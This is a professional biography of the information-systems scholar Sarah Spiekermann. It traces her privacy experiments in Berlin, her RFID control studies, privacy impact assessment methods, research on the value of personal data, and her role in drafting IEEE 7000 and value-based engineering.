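# Sarah Spiekermann: a professional biography, from privacy research to WU Vienna and IEEE 7000

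## Studies, doctorate and privacy research in Berlin, 1992 to 2009

Sarah Spiekermann (also Spiekermann-Hoff, born 1973) is a German-Austrian scholar of information systems who has chaired the Institute for Information Systems and Society at WU Vienna, the city's university of economics and business, since 2009. Her first experiments measured how people treat their own data online. Two decades later she helped lead the volunteer group that wrote IEEE 7000, a 2021 engineering standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Her career matters to the ethics of technology because she first studied users and later helped write rules for engineers, and her early findings bear directly on what such rules can achieve.

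Information systems, in German *Wirtschaftsinformatik*, is the academic field between business studies and computer science. Its scholars study how firms and customers use computer systems, drawing on economics and psychology. Spiekermann came to the field from business studies. London Speaker Bureau's *Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff* gives Düsseldorf as her birthplace, and a dated CV, European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff*, lists her studies and early career. From 1992 to 1997 she studied business administration at the University of Passau and at the business school ESCP-EAP in Paris, Oxford and Berlin. She then worked for two years in Berlin as a consultant with A.T. Kearney, and in 2000 she became a doctoral student at Humboldt University.

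After the doctorate, in 2001, she spent a little over a year in Paris as a strategic marketing manager for the Silicon Valley company Openwave. She returned to Humboldt in 2003 to manage the Berlin Research Centre on Internet Economics and work towards her habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification for a professorship in German-speaking countries. She completed it in 2007 with Oliver Günther, the director of Humboldt's Institute of Information Systems, as her adviser. The following year she founded skillMap, a Humboldt spin-off that, according to the author biography *Univ. Prof. Dr. Sarah Spiekermann*, visualised social networks. She also lectured at the University of Halle-Wittenberg. Halle offered her a tenured post in 2008, as did Mannheim in 2009, the year she took the chair in Vienna.

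### The shopping experiment of December 2000

In her dissertation, *Online information search with electronic agents* (2001), Spiekermann studied what moves people to search for products with an electronic agent, what holds them back, and what role privacy plays. Agents at that time were simple programs that asked shoppers questions and ranked products by their answers. For an article from the same line of research, *Drivers and Impediments of Consumer Online Information Search*, Spiekermann, Temme and Strobel (2005) observed 116 people shopping for cameras. They tested whether the factors that marketing scholars used to explain search in ordinary shops, such as the perceived risk of a purchase or the buyer's knowledge of the product, also explained search online. They added privacy concerns to these factors and treated searching with an agent and searching without one as separate kinds of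 behaviour.

Other researchers have drawn most on the part of this early work that concerns the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behaviour. Surveys around 2000 regularly found that internet users worried about their privacy, and policy in both Europe and the United States relied on that worry. European law gave people rights over their data. American companies published privacy statements, expecting that customers would read them and avoid shops with poor privacy practices. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a technical standard, was meant to automate the comparison by warning users when a site's policy did not match their settings. But the surveys had measured only attitudes. *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) compared what people said with what the same people then did.

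They built an online shop at Humboldt University that offered more than 50 compact cameras and 100 winter jackets, without brand names. In December 2000, 206 volunteers, 95 percent of them students, came to a computer laboratory to use the shop. Anyone who bought something spent their own money, but a lottery gave one participant in ten a 60 percent discount. Before shopping, each person filled in a paper questionnaire that included questions on which kinds of personal data they would reveal online. Each then signed one of two privacy statements. The soft version described the recipient of the data as a reputable European company and listed the customer's rights under EU law. The harsh version stated only that the data would go to an anonymous entity, for uses the experimenters did not know.

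A three-dimensional animated sales bot named Luci greeted visitors to the shop. The first page had a field for the visitor's home address, with no reason given, and buttons to save the address or continue without it. Up to 56 multiple-choice questions followed, each with a "no answer" option. The researchers had developed them with sales staff from a Berlin store and had deliberately included more than a customer would expect to answer. Some were about the product, such as how strong a zoom it should have, some about its use, and some about the buyer. A few were irrelevant to the choice of product, such as how photogenic or conceited shoppers considered themselves.

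To weight the answers, the team used a pre-study in which 39 people had rated every question. Annacker, Spiekermann and Strobel (2001), in *E-privacy*, treated giving up private information as a cost of searching, comparable to the time a search takes. A question's cost was lower when people found it more legitimate and more important to the sale, and higher when it was harder to answer. A shopper's disclosure score was the sum of the costs of all the questions they answered. In the ratings, 32 percent of the camera questions and 39 percent of the jacket questions scored below the midpoint of the legitimacy scale.

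The researchers excluded six people with missing data and 29 who had not seen several of the questions, which left 171 for the analysis. A cluster analysis of the questionnaires produced four types. The "marginally concerned" had few worries, while "privacy fundamentalists" were reluctant to reveal almost anything. Earlier American work had placed everyone in between in a single pragmatic majority. Spiekermann and her co-authors divided this group into "identity concerned" people, who guarded their name, address and email, and "profiling averse" people, who guarded information about their interests, hobbies and health.

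| Privacy type | People | Gave home address (soft statement) | Gave home address (harsh statement) | In the highest band of disclosure to Luci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally concerned | 42 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 22 | 100% |
| Profiling averse | 45 | 9 of 19 | 7 of 26 | 78% |
| Identity concerned | 34 | 1 of 14 | 7 of 20 | 97% |
| Privacy fundamentalists | 50 | 7 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 78% |
| All | 171 | 31 of 78 | 33 of 93 | 87% |

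Even the privacy fundamentalists answered 86 percent of Luci's questions, only ten percentage points fewer than the participants who hardly cared about privacy. About a quarter of the fundamentalists also entered a home address without being given a reason to. Only three of the 171 participants avoided the dialogue. Many wrote afterwards that they had liked it and felt that the bot addressed them personally.

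Attitudes still had some effect. Across both statements, 64 percent of the marginally concerned gave their address, against 26 percent of the fundamentalists and 24 percent of the identity concerned. The four types also differed significantly in how much they disclosed to the bot. People acted on their stated preferences to some extent when asked directly for their address on a form, but much less during a pleasant conversation.

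The privacy statements made no measurable difference to what people told Luci. On addresses, Spiekermann and colleagues suggested that the mention of EU law had given participants a false sense of security, since 40 percent gave their address under the soft statement and 35 percent under the harsh one. This is the paper's weakest claim, because the difference was far from statistically significant, the identity-concerned group showed a large difference in the opposite direction, and the soft statement also vouched for the company.

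The experiment's strength is that it recorded what people did in a shop where they could really buy, minutes after they had stated their preferences. The participants were students on a fast university connection, so the results cannot show how the general public behaves. The shop had no version without the bot, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of Luci's charm. The experimenters could tell from the logs that people answered, but not whether they answered truthfully, although participants had been asked to refuse rather than lie. Good recommendations depended on the answers, so even worried shoppers had a sensible reason to cooperate. Most participants had also withheld their address, so they may have felt that a remark about holiday photographs would do them little harm.

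Researchers later came to call this gap the "privacy paradox". The review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* contrasts surveys showing strong concern with a 2013 result in which internet users valued their browsing history at about seven euros. Such findings do not show that people place little value on privacy, although some economists drew that conclusion. *Impacts of Contextualized Communication of Privacy*, a report on a web-store experiment, argues that people decide about privacy far more consistently in concrete situations than in advance. If so, a general questionnaire filled in before shopping is a poor guide to any particular decision, which would partly explain the mismatch in Berlin. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2022) observe that people also reveal information unwittingly, and such disclosures are not evidence of how much they value it. Some shoppers will pay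 a premium for a more protective website when its privacy practices are easy to see.

The 2001 result therefore holds in a narrower form than its most quoted version. It is good evidence that stated concern about privacy does not protect people in an inviting situation, but poor evidence that the concern is insincere. Spiekermann and her co-authors mostly drew the practical conclusion themselves, that protective tools had to work for users with moderate computer skills and not rely on their vigilance. They proposed finer categories in P3P, so that a site would have to indicate whether its questions helped customers choose a product, and software that let customers shop under pseudonyms. Their tone was still that of a business school. They thought marketers' fear of intruding with personal questions was unfounded, and they looked for a way to give companies rich data while giving customers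 privacy.

### Radio tags and the idea of perceived control

From the autumn of 2003 Spiekermann worked on radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses small tags on goods that a reader can identify from a distance. Retailers saw the tags as a successor to the barcode. Unlike a barcode, which identifies a type of product, an RFID tag can carry a number unique to each item. In her scenarios, the tags responded at five to eight metres. Unless someone disables it at the till, the tag in a coat continues to respond to readers after the customer has left the shop. People in focus groups worried that strangers could see what they owned or track their movements without their noticing. Berthold, Günther and Spiekermann (2005) examined how far such fears were justified and turned them into requirements for the design of the system.

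The Metro Group, a German retailer then introducing RFID in a trial store, paid for a series of consumer studies. Günther and Spiekermann (2005), in *RFID and the Perception of Control*, reported on 129 people who watched a film about the shop of the future. The film explained the technology neutrally and presented two benefits that would continue after the purchase: a refrigerator that tracks its contents, and the return of goods without a receipt. It had two versions, which differed only in how they described privacy protection. In the version shown to 74 participants, the checkout locked every tag, and the owner could unlock tags later with a personal password. The other 55 were told that tags would stay on, while a mobile phone operator stored each customer's preferences and blocked any reader whose stated purpose did not match them.

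At the end, participants chose between the protection they had just seen and permanently disabling ("killing") the tags at the checkout. Most (73.4 percent) chose to kill the tags, only 18 percent would trust the protective technology, and 8.6 percent were undecided. Opposition was somewhat stronger to the operator scheme (78.2 percent) than to the password (69.9 percent), but the difference was not significant. Most participants rated the services as attractive and both tools as fairly easy to use, so ignorance of the benefits does not explain the result. Better-educated participants felt even less in control than the rest.

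The finding is more credible than that of a typical sponsored study because it was unwelcome both to the sponsor, which wanted live tags for its after-sales services, and to Spiekermann, who had devised the password scheme with the computer scientist Oliver Berthold and held a partial patent on it. She set out the wider programme in *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, a book-length draft from 2007. The 129 people were two of four groups in a study of 234 Berlin residents, so "representative" in the 2005 article means that the sample matched German demographics but came from one city. In a second study, of 306 people from four regions, a majority again preferred to kill the tags. Of the 175 participants who explained their choice about the password, 108 preferred to kill the tags, and 70 percent of those 108 gave some form of distrust as the reason. They expected that someone would hack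 the password or that the scanning would continue regardless.

The RFID studies are better evidence of how people felt about the technology than of what they would have done with it, because they recorded only what people said. Her own earlier shopping experiment had shown that people do not act as they say they will. More than four in five participants in the RFID studies had never heard of the technology before that day, and nobody tested whether they would have had their tags permanently disabled at a real till, with a queue behind them and a warranty to lose.

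In her analysis, that feeling was helplessness. Participants rated their helplessness above 4 on a five-point scale under both schemes, even though the password gave them full technical control of their tags. Users could therefore control a system without believing that they did. Spiekermann made perceived control her central concept, defining it as a person's belief that the electronic environment acts only in ways he or she has explicitly allowed.

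The concept drew on several sources. Mark Weiser, the computer scientist who coined the term "ubiquitous computing" for a world of networked everyday objects, had remarked that its social problem, though usually discussed as privacy, was really one of control. The psychologist Irwin Altman had defined privacy itself as control over access to the self. Following another psychologist, James Averill, Spiekermann separated cognitive, decisional and behavioural control, and drew a requirement from each: people must know when a reader is scanning their tags, be able to decide whether it may, and be able to stop it. She then checked 71 papers on RFID privacy against these requirements. About 80 percent of the proposals met none of them, and most dealt with fitting cryptography onto tiny chips.

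Her data gave her another reason to measure control rather than privacy. In the second RFID study, people's stated concern for privacy did not predict whether they would kill the tags. In a separate survey, 3,941 people recruited with the help of the newspaper *Die Zeit* judged four scenarios, which included an intelligent refrigerator and a car that arranges its own garage visits. Privacy concerns mattered less than many specialists had expected. People's feelings about the service mattered a great deal, and these depended on how much control they thought they would keep.

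The measure was weaker than the concept. Spiekermann began with fifteen questions and kept eight, covering ease of use, information and helplessness. She dropped the questions about choice and power because they gave inconsistent results across the two protection schemes, and acknowledged that the scale now covered less of what control means. Choice is arguably central to control. Answers to the two remaining questions on helplessness were only weakly correlated, though much of the interpretation depends on that feeling. She rewrote that part of the scale for the second study.

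Readers who know Spiekermann as an ethicist may be surprised that she disclaimed any interest in normative judgements about where the technology should go in the preface to the 2007 draft. She wanted to know how markets would react, and how such systems should be designed "in order to sell". But in the same preface she criticised industry bodies for playing down the effects of RFID on privacy, and consumer organisations reprinted her analysis of the risks. Later, when she was in Vienna, she helped draft a European framework for assessing RFID systems.

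### Privacy by policy and privacy by architecture

At the end of the Berlin period, *Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) brought scattered research on electronic privacy together into a guide for people who build systems. Lorrie Faith Cranor, a specialist in usable privacy tools at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had helped to develop P3P. Spiekermann also held an adjunct post at Carnegie Mellon, but her biographies differ on the dates. The CV from European Forum Alpbach gives 2009 to 2010, and *Univ. Prof. Dr. Sarah Spiekermann* gives 2006 to 2009. Her cooperation with Cranor began before 2009, since Cranor had commented on the RFID studies by 2007 and the joint article appeared in January 2009.

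The framework distinguishes two ways of protecting people's privacy. Under privacy by policy, a company collects personal data but commits to rules on their use, tells customers what it does and gives them some choice about it. Under privacy by architecture, designers build the system to collect little personal data, or none that it can tie to a person. Two design decisions largely determine where a system falls, as Kafura (2009) explained to his students at Virginia Tech in *Design for Privacy*. These are how much the system depends on a central server and how far it needs to identify its users, when a pseudonym or proof of a single attribute might be enough.

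A service that uses a phone's location can illustrate both approaches. In the policy version, the phone sends its position to the operator's server, and the customer has to trust the operator's promise to delete the record after a time and share it only with consent. In the architectural version, the phone calculates its own position and finds the nearest pharmacy on a stored map. The operator never receives the customer's location, so no such promise is necessary.

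Notice and choice protect only those who read the notice and act on it, and in the Berlin shopping experiment the choice of privacy statement had made no difference to what people told a friendly bot. An architecture that withholds the data protects users whether or not they are paying attention. But it does less to make them feel in control, as the distrust of the password scheme had shown, and it requires a company to give up data that it may regard as an asset. This last obstacle proved hard to overcome. *Engineering Privacy* was meant to give engineers concrete guidance, but six years later *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) found that privacy-enhancing technologies were effective in research and pilot projects but, with a few exceptions such as encryption, had still not become standard.

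## The Vienna chair, privacy rules and the data economy, 2009 to 2017

After taking the chair at WU Vienna in 2009, Spiekermann worked on procedures that would make companies examine their own systems, and studied what happens when customers learn that their data have a price. Her institute was first called the Institute for Management Information Systems and later the Institute for Information Systems and Society. *Professor Sarah Spiekermann*, the Oxford Internet Institute's profile from her visiting fellowship there between April and June 2014, lists research on what people disclose online, how they react to advertising and how to design computer systems that support human values.

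### The RFID framework of 2011

Spiekermann co-edited a voluntary European framework for privacy impact assessments (PIAs). A PIA is a structured check of a system's privacy risks and the controls that address them, which the operator carries out before using the system. According to the Oxford profile and a 2015 conference biography, re:publica's *Sarah Spiekermann*, she "co-authored US/EU privacy regulation for RFID technology", but the word "regulation" is wrong because the framework was voluntary.

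The framework began with the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Recommendation on the implementation of privacy and data protection principles* (2009), which called on industry to write it and submit it to the Article 29 Working Party, an independent advisory body on data protection. Industry representatives delivered a draft in March 2010, but the Working Party declined to endorse it. Its *Opinion 9/2011 on the revised Industry Proposal* (2011) lists three gaps in the 2010 draft: it had no clear method for assessing risk, ignored tags that people carry beyond the operator's premises, and did not address the Commission's principle that shops should deactivate tags at the till.

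The EU's network security agency, ENISA, then helped the Commission to moderate a meeting between the parties in October 2010, which led to a new version, according to ENISA's *Signing Ceremony of the Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework* (2011). The Working Party endorsed the revised text on 11 February 2011. On 6 April Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the Commission, signed it in Brussels with the heads of the Working Party and ENISA and representatives of industry.

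GS1 (2011), the organisation that manages barcode standards, said that commercial companies had developed the procedures under its leadership. WU Vienna's press release *Hart umkämpfte Selbstverpflichtung zum Datenschutz bei RFID* ("Hard-fought self-commitment to data protection in RFID", 2011) names as editors Spiekermann and Marisa Jimenez, who had worked at GS1 until November 2010. Academics and privacy advocates also took part in the negotiations. Spiekermann said that it had taken a great deal of discussion to reconcile the very different views of European and American companies on data protection. This may explain the "US" in her biographies, but no American authority signed the framework.

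The European Commission called the result a "voluntary agreement" in *New guidelines to address privacy concerns over use of smart tags* (2011). European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil rights groups, called it "a kind of co-regulation instrument" in *New Guidelines to RFID Privacy Impact Assessments* (2011). EDRi's description is the most exact, since public bodies set the task and approved the framework. Operators had to obey data protection law whether or not they used the framework. A European standard, *RFID privacy impact assessment process*, later turned parts of it into formal procedures. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required impact assessments wherever the processing of personal data poses a high risk.

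Under the *Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (2011), an operator first uses a decision tree to determine whether the system needs an assessment and how detailed the assessment must be. The operator then describes the system, estimates the likelihood and size of each risk, chooses controls and records the remaining risks. The report should be available to the data protection authority at least six weeks before the system goes live. Shops must deactivate tags at the till unless the customer agrees to keep them active or the shop's own assessment concludes that leaving them active is unlikely to threaten privacy.

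The Metro Group, which had paid for Spiekermann's consumer studies in Berlin and had sent a representative to the signing, soon relied on that exception. EDRi's *RFID PIA* (2011) reports that a Metro manager told a conference in May 2011 that the company left its tags active and switched them off on request, because its assessment had found no likely threat. The company had received only one such request, from a data protection group touring the store. EDRi objected that the assessment wrongly assumed the tags stored no personal data, since the Working Party had stated that a unique number counts as personal data once a person carries it.

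EDRi attributed the lack of requests to customers not knowing about the technology. That is plausible, since most participants in the Berlin studies chose to kill the tags once they knew about it. But the customers' inaction also fits the gap between attitudes and behaviour in Spiekermann's shopping experiment. On either explanation, nearly every tag stays in its default setting, which the framework let the retailer choose.

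Spiekermann wanted stricter rules than the text she had edited. In a January 2011 interview with the trade magazine *RFID im Blick*, titled *Passwortschutz heißt der Königsweg* ("password protection is the best way"), she said that an opt-out was not enough, and she still favoured the kind of password scheme she had devised in Berlin. She called it absurd that GS1's standard did not provide for passing a tag's kill command, which disables it, along the supply chain to the checkout. She also suggested cheaper remedies: tags on labels that customers tear off, shoe-sole tags whose antennas break when the owner walks, and readers that do not record the time to the second, which alone would prevent much tracking.

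Her biographies also credit her with advising the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Oxford Internet Institute and *Sarah Spiekermann*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, mention this work but name no committee, report or date. Her best-documented work with the Commission was on the RFID framework, as an editor of a text that industry submitted for approval, not as an adviser.

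### An assessment in seven steps

The framework set out what companies should assess but gave them little guidance on how to do it. Spiekermann and Marie Oetzel, a researcher at her institute, therefore developed a more detailed method with the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). According to BSI's *Privacy Impact Assessments (PIAs)*, the two institutions presented it in Berlin on 25 November 2011 as a guideline for RFID operators. *A systematic methodology for privacy impact assessments* (Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel, 2014) gives the full academic account. Spiekermann and Oetzel borrowed the method's structure from security engineering, where assessors list what they must protect, then what threatens it, and then a defence against each threat. One of their three test cases was a shop with tagged goods, smart shelves and trolleys, self-checkout and a loyalty card containing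 a tag.

The first step is to describe the system's components, functions, data flows and physical surroundings. The hard part is deciding where the system ends. For example, a shop that regards its tagged stock as a matter of logistics still has to include its loyalty programme in the assessment, because barcodes can link the stock records to the programme, which identifies customers by name.

In the second step, the company sets its privacy targets. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel took the targets mainly from EU data protection law and rewrote its principles as actions that engineers can carry out and auditors can check. One target for the shop is to use personal data only for the purposes it has stated.

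In the third step, the company determines how much protection each target needs. It asks what would happen first to itself, and then to the people whose data it holds, if it missed the target. It considers five kinds of damage, including damage to a person's reputation, freedom or finances, and rates each as limited, considerable or devastating. The worst rating sets the need for protection at low, medium or high. If strangers could follow a customer by the tag in her coat, the shop might lose little, but she could suffer a considerable loss of freedom. The target would then need at least medium protection.

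Fourth, the company lists everything that could prevent it from reaching each target. It numbers the threats to link each one to a target, which makes gaps visible. In the shop, one threat is that a tag still responds to scanners after the sale, and the retailer or someone else uses it to recognise the customer.

The fifth step assigns controls, which must be stronger where the need for protection is higher. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel recommended that the shop kill or deactivate all tags at the checkout, except any a customer explicitly asks to keep for a later service. They also advised the shop to keep logistics data separate from customer data, delete or anonymise records it no longer needs, and offer customers loyalty cards under a pseudonym.

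In the sixth step, the company checks whether the controls are feasible and records the remaining risks. These include the risk that a customer who keeps a tag active to use a service can still be recognised by it. In the seventh step, the company writes a report, with a full version for managers and authorities and a short version for the public.

The method differs from the 2011 framework in its treatment of probability. Security assessors usually rank threats by how likely they are. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel argued that this is wrong for privacy, because a threat to a human right must be addressed however unlikely it is. But after testing the method with experts, they had assessors label each threat "likely" or "unlikely", and only likely threats require a control. A retailer that considers tracking unlikely can therefore still reach Metro's conclusion, although it must record that judgement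 where an auditor can question it.

Their use of the law as the source of targets is also open to challenge. They compared EU rules with a list of privacy harms by the American legal scholar Daniel Solove and concluded that a company which took the rules seriously would address all of them. But Spiekermann's own research had found that people feared automated objects would restrict them in their homes, which the law did not cover. The article acknowledges this and recommends an extra target for RFID, giving people the final say over automatic reactions. Consulting the people affected is therefore essential to the method, though it is the part a busy company can most easily skip.

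The evidence that the method works is thin. Six experts in risk management, IT and security tried it in workshops, most of which lasted six to eight hours. They valued the list of targets but worried about the work of documenting a system. They could follow the steps, but they found it hard to take the customer's point of view and lacked the knowledge to choose good controls. For example, they did not know that pseudonyms could serve to minimise data. The workshops could not show that a finished assessment leads to a safer product. At the Berlin event, the fashion company Gerry Weber reported on its practical experience with the guideline, but Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel described their own tests as theoretical. Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on privacy impact assessments in general and still found little evidence of how they work in practice.

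### Personal data as an asset

While she was writing procedures for companies, Spiekermann returned to experiments on users. Economists had tried to price personal data mostly by studying people as they decided whether to reveal it. In *Psychology of Ownership and Asset Defense*, Spiekermann, Korunovska and Bauer (2012) studied information that people had already given away. They asked 1,059 Facebook users in an online survey to imagine logging in to find their entire profile threatened with deletion or sale, and to state how much they would pay to save it. Some participants first learned that a third party was interested in their information.

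People valued their data considerably more when they knew that someone wanted to buy them. The feeling of owning the data explained far more of the valuation than concern about privacy did. This fits her RFID research, in which stated privacy concern had also predicted little. Any single figure for what people think their data are worth is doubtful, since it depends on whether they know that someone wants to buy.

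The sums are less reliable than the comparison between groups, because nobody had to pay. The offers made under the two threats also measure different things, since people pay to prevent deletion in order to save photographs and contacts, but pay to prevent a sale in order to regain control of their data. A user who feels that the data already belong to her might refuse to pay for them, and a low offer would then reflect anger rather than indifference.

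Anger did appear in the follow-up, a survey experiment with 1,269 Facebook users. Spiekermann-Hoff and Korunovska (2016) used it in *Towards a Value Theory for Personal Data* to build a general account of how people value their data. Awareness that data are a tradable asset was again the strongest influence. In the journal version, Spiekermann and Korunovska (2017) reported that most users resisted when they knew they had lost control over their data, and that many dropped out of the market altogether. They advised companies to give users tools for controlling their data. Companies could also draw a less welcome lesson from these results, that they benefit from keeping customers unaware of the trade.

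By then Spiekermann had moved from measuring this market to proposing reforms. *A vision for global privacy bridges* (Spiekermann and Novotny, 2015) combined technical and legal measures for international data markets. In her Oxford profile, she said she wanted to know how such markets could work while preserving people's privacy.

Many scholars see a contradiction between a right to privacy and a market for personal data, a conflict the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson discussed as early as 2000. If privacy is an inalienable right, people should not be able to sell it, just as they should not be able to sell their votes. In an open market, those who need money would also be the first to sell.

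Spiekermann and Novotny began their answer by pointing out that companies already buy and sell personal data despite data protection law, mostly without people's knowledge or active consent. Refusing to speak of a market therefore does not protect anyone. In a newspaper column, Spiekermann (2012) added, drawing on her experiments, that people who learn of this trade want to take part and become angry if they have no say in its terms.

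This is a good reply to critics who imagine the alternative is no market at all, but it does not show that people should be able to sell everything they are willing to sell. Her own shopping experiment is a reason for caution, because the terms people signed made no difference to what they told the bot. People could consent just as easily in a data market, so legal and technical limits on what buyers may do would have to protect them.

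In September 2016 Spiekermann and the Viennese privacy researcher Wolfie Christl published *Networks of Control*, a book-length report on corporate surveillance and digital tracking. That year she also founded the Privacy and Sustainable Computing Lab at WU Vienna, which became the Sustainability Lab in 2020.

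## IEEE 7000 and value-based engineering, 2015 to 2026

Spiekermann's privacy impact assessments had given companies a way to protect one value. In *Ethical IT Innovation*, Spiekermann (2016) extended the idea to values in general, including freedom, health, friendship and dignity. The textbook, first published as an e-book in November 2015, describes an "Ethical System Development Life Cycle", in which engineers make deliberate ethical choices at each stage of planning, analysing and designing a system. Spiekermann returned to the privacy of people surrounded by RFID tags for its long case study. She later judged that the book had not solved its central problem, which was how to translate a value such as dignity into a particular feature of a system.

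### The P7000 working group

Spiekermann took the problem to a group of practitioners. On 30 June 2016, the engineers' association IEEE approved a project to write a standard on ethics in system design (IEEE, 2021). The volunteers who wrote it formed the P7000 working group. The "P" means that a standard is still in draft.

Spiekermann was the group's vice-chair, though some profiles call her co-chair or leader. The list of participants in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, names Ali Hessami as chair, Spiekermann as vice-chair and Annette Reilly as technical editor. Her title understates her influence on the text. She helped initiate the project, and she writes in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022) that her textbook was the starting point and that she wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017.

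The other members shaped the standard before and after that draft. In the first months they decided not to focus it on AI or "ethical algorithms", which they thought would narrow its mission. Many of them stressed that engineers lacked the time and autonomy to work on values. After the first draft, four subgroups worked on the order of the processes, control over data that passes between companies, risk-based design and the ethical foundations. Ruth Lewis, an Australian IT consultant, developed the concept of the ethical value requirement with Spiekermann. Members also wanted companies to check their choice of values against human rights agreements and local law. The group answered more than a thousand comments, and IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021, after 93 percent of the 77 experts who voted had accepted it.

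### Why not start from a list of values?

By then companies and public bodies had published dozens of lists of principles for ethical technology. A review by Jobin and colleagues covered 84 of them and found that the most widely accepted values were transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. In *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2021), Spiekermann agreed that software would improve if engineers took these five seriously. She compared them to hygiene because they are necessary but not enough to make a system good.

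Spiekermann objects mainly that short, general lists of principles miss what matters in a particular product. In 2017 the American version of Alexa told a sad user it wished it had arms to cuddle them, while Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. The developers had to choose between compassion and toughness, perhaps for millions of children, and the usual lists include neither value.

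She also argues that a list distracts people from looking. Students at WU Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers' location in a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list that included privacy, named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group, which had no list, visited the shop and talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and minded less about privacy if they received that help in return.

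The comparison cannot show that the list was to blame, because the second group also went to the shop. The customers' answer is also a weak guide to design, since shoppers who worried about privacy in Spiekermann's own 2000 experiment had told a friendly sales bot almost everything. She is aware of the danger, and her method brings the lists back later, when the company compares its priorities with laws and existing guidelines. In the 2021 article, this check puts privacy back above help. Her disagreement over value lists is therefore mostly about when to consult them.

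### The processes, applied to a telemedicine start-up

IEEE 7000 is a process standard, which means it sets out what an organisation must do, not what its product must look like. The fullest published example is a Viennese start-up, called TM in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020). Till Winkler was a doctoral student at Spiekermann's institute and a member of the working group. TM planned to let patients talk by video to a general practitioner, who would make a first diagnosis, write prescriptions or sick notes, and refer them to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly. The researchers went through the early processes with the company and used its plans to illustrate the later ones.

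A project begins with the concept of operations and context exploration, in which the team describes what the system will do, whose data it will use, who will run its parts and whom it will affect. TM intended to use another company's video software and to store health records in a commercial cloud. If the cloud provider lost the records, patients would stop trusting TM however secure its own software was, but such a small firm could hardly inspect its suppliers. The researchers identified 20 stakeholders, including users, such as students wanting a sick note on exam day, and people who might never use the service but could still suffer from it, such as young doctors without the reputation to earn a good rating. Describing the data already exposed a conflict, because specialists would expect their ratings to remain confidential, while TM was considering exploiting them commercially.

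In the next process, value elicitation and prioritisation, stakeholders answer three questions drawn from ethical theories. They consider all the good and bad consequences of the system's widespread use (utilitarianism), what the system would do to people's character (virtue ethics), and which of the values at stake they would want everyone to protect on principle (duty ethics). Teams should add a question from the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the region where they will sell the system, although the TM project used only the three Western theories.

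TM's business plan had named 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The three questions produced 214 possible negative effects and 253 positive ones. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, give 54 violations and 63 positive values for the same company, apparently because they counted each distinct value once. They say that students of innovation management came up with these, so students seem to have stood in for at least some of the patients and doctors. The virtue question led to the most original ideas, such as that doctors who rate one another might become competitive and dishonest, and that patients might find it easier to lie on a video call.

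A "value lead", a new role defined in the standard, then groups the ideas around core values. For TM this took several days and yielded 14 clusters, chosen mainly by how often people had mentioned a value. Managers and stakeholders rank the clusters by seven criteria, including that the organisation must not use people merely as a means and that its leaders must be able to take personal responsibility for the ranking.

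The researchers spread the 14 clusters on a table and rearranged them with TM's chief executive. They advised him to put knowledge first and build a platform where doctors helped each other with difficult cases, which would gradually produce a database of referrals. He preferred equality, meaning a simple help desk that would send any patient, insured or not, to a good specialist. The choice affected the technical design, because a platform where doctors share patient records must be highly secure, while a help desk can store very little.

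In the third process the team turns each value into ethical value requirements (EVRs) for the organisation or the system. For equality, TM would have to recruit specialists willing to treat uninsured patients at an affordable price, since the recommended specialists might otherwise turn them away. This is an organisational requirement that software cannot meet. A technical requirement could be to hide a patient's insurance status from the doctor on the call. Experts also add what stakeholders overlook. TM's stakeholders understood privacy as control over health data, security and anonymity, but European data protection law also gives patients the right to take their data elsewhere. Each requirement should have a threshold that someone can test later.

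Risk-based design takes the analysis of threats and controls from Spiekermann's privacy impact assessments and applies it to any value. Most requirements need only a light version, done alongside ordinary product development. TM's health data would need the full analysis, because European law treats such data as sensitive. Engineers must supply much of the technical knowledge themselves, since ISO/IEC/IEEE state that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. The experts who tried out her earlier privacy method had struggled with this.

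Transparency management runs alongside the other processes. The team keeps a Value Register, a numbered record that links each core value to its requirements and controls. Spiekermann and Winkler want executives to sign the priorities and engineers to sign the risks they accept. They note that at Volkswagen it took months to establish who had decided to build the software that falsified emission figures.

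TM did not follow the advice. When the researchers presented their results a year into the project, the chief executive did not want to hear that ratings could create distrust among doctors. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations and gave up the ranking when they refused to cooperate. The analysis had identified an important problem, and he might have saved that year by paying attention to it earlier. But some items on a list of more than 200 possible negative effects are likely to come true, and nobody built the alternative that the researchers recommended.

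### Where value-based engineering goes further

Spiekermann distinguishes value-based engineering (VBE), her own method, from the IEEE 7000 standard, which she helped to write. VBE is based on the material value ethics of Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher who held that values are real and that people grasp them through feeling, as attraction or repulsion. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, privacy remains valuable even if an executive thinks it outdated.

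IEEE 7000 draws on Scheler's distinctions to separate a core value, such as security, from the qualities in which people experience it, such as confidentiality, and from the "value dispositions" that engineers can build, such as encryption. The working group preferred to call the qualities "value demonstrators". VBE also adopts Scheler's belief that values have a natural order, in which higher values last longer, satisfy more deeply and need no further purpose. Respect between doctors therefore ranks above the efficiency of a database. The seven criteria in the standard do not include this order.

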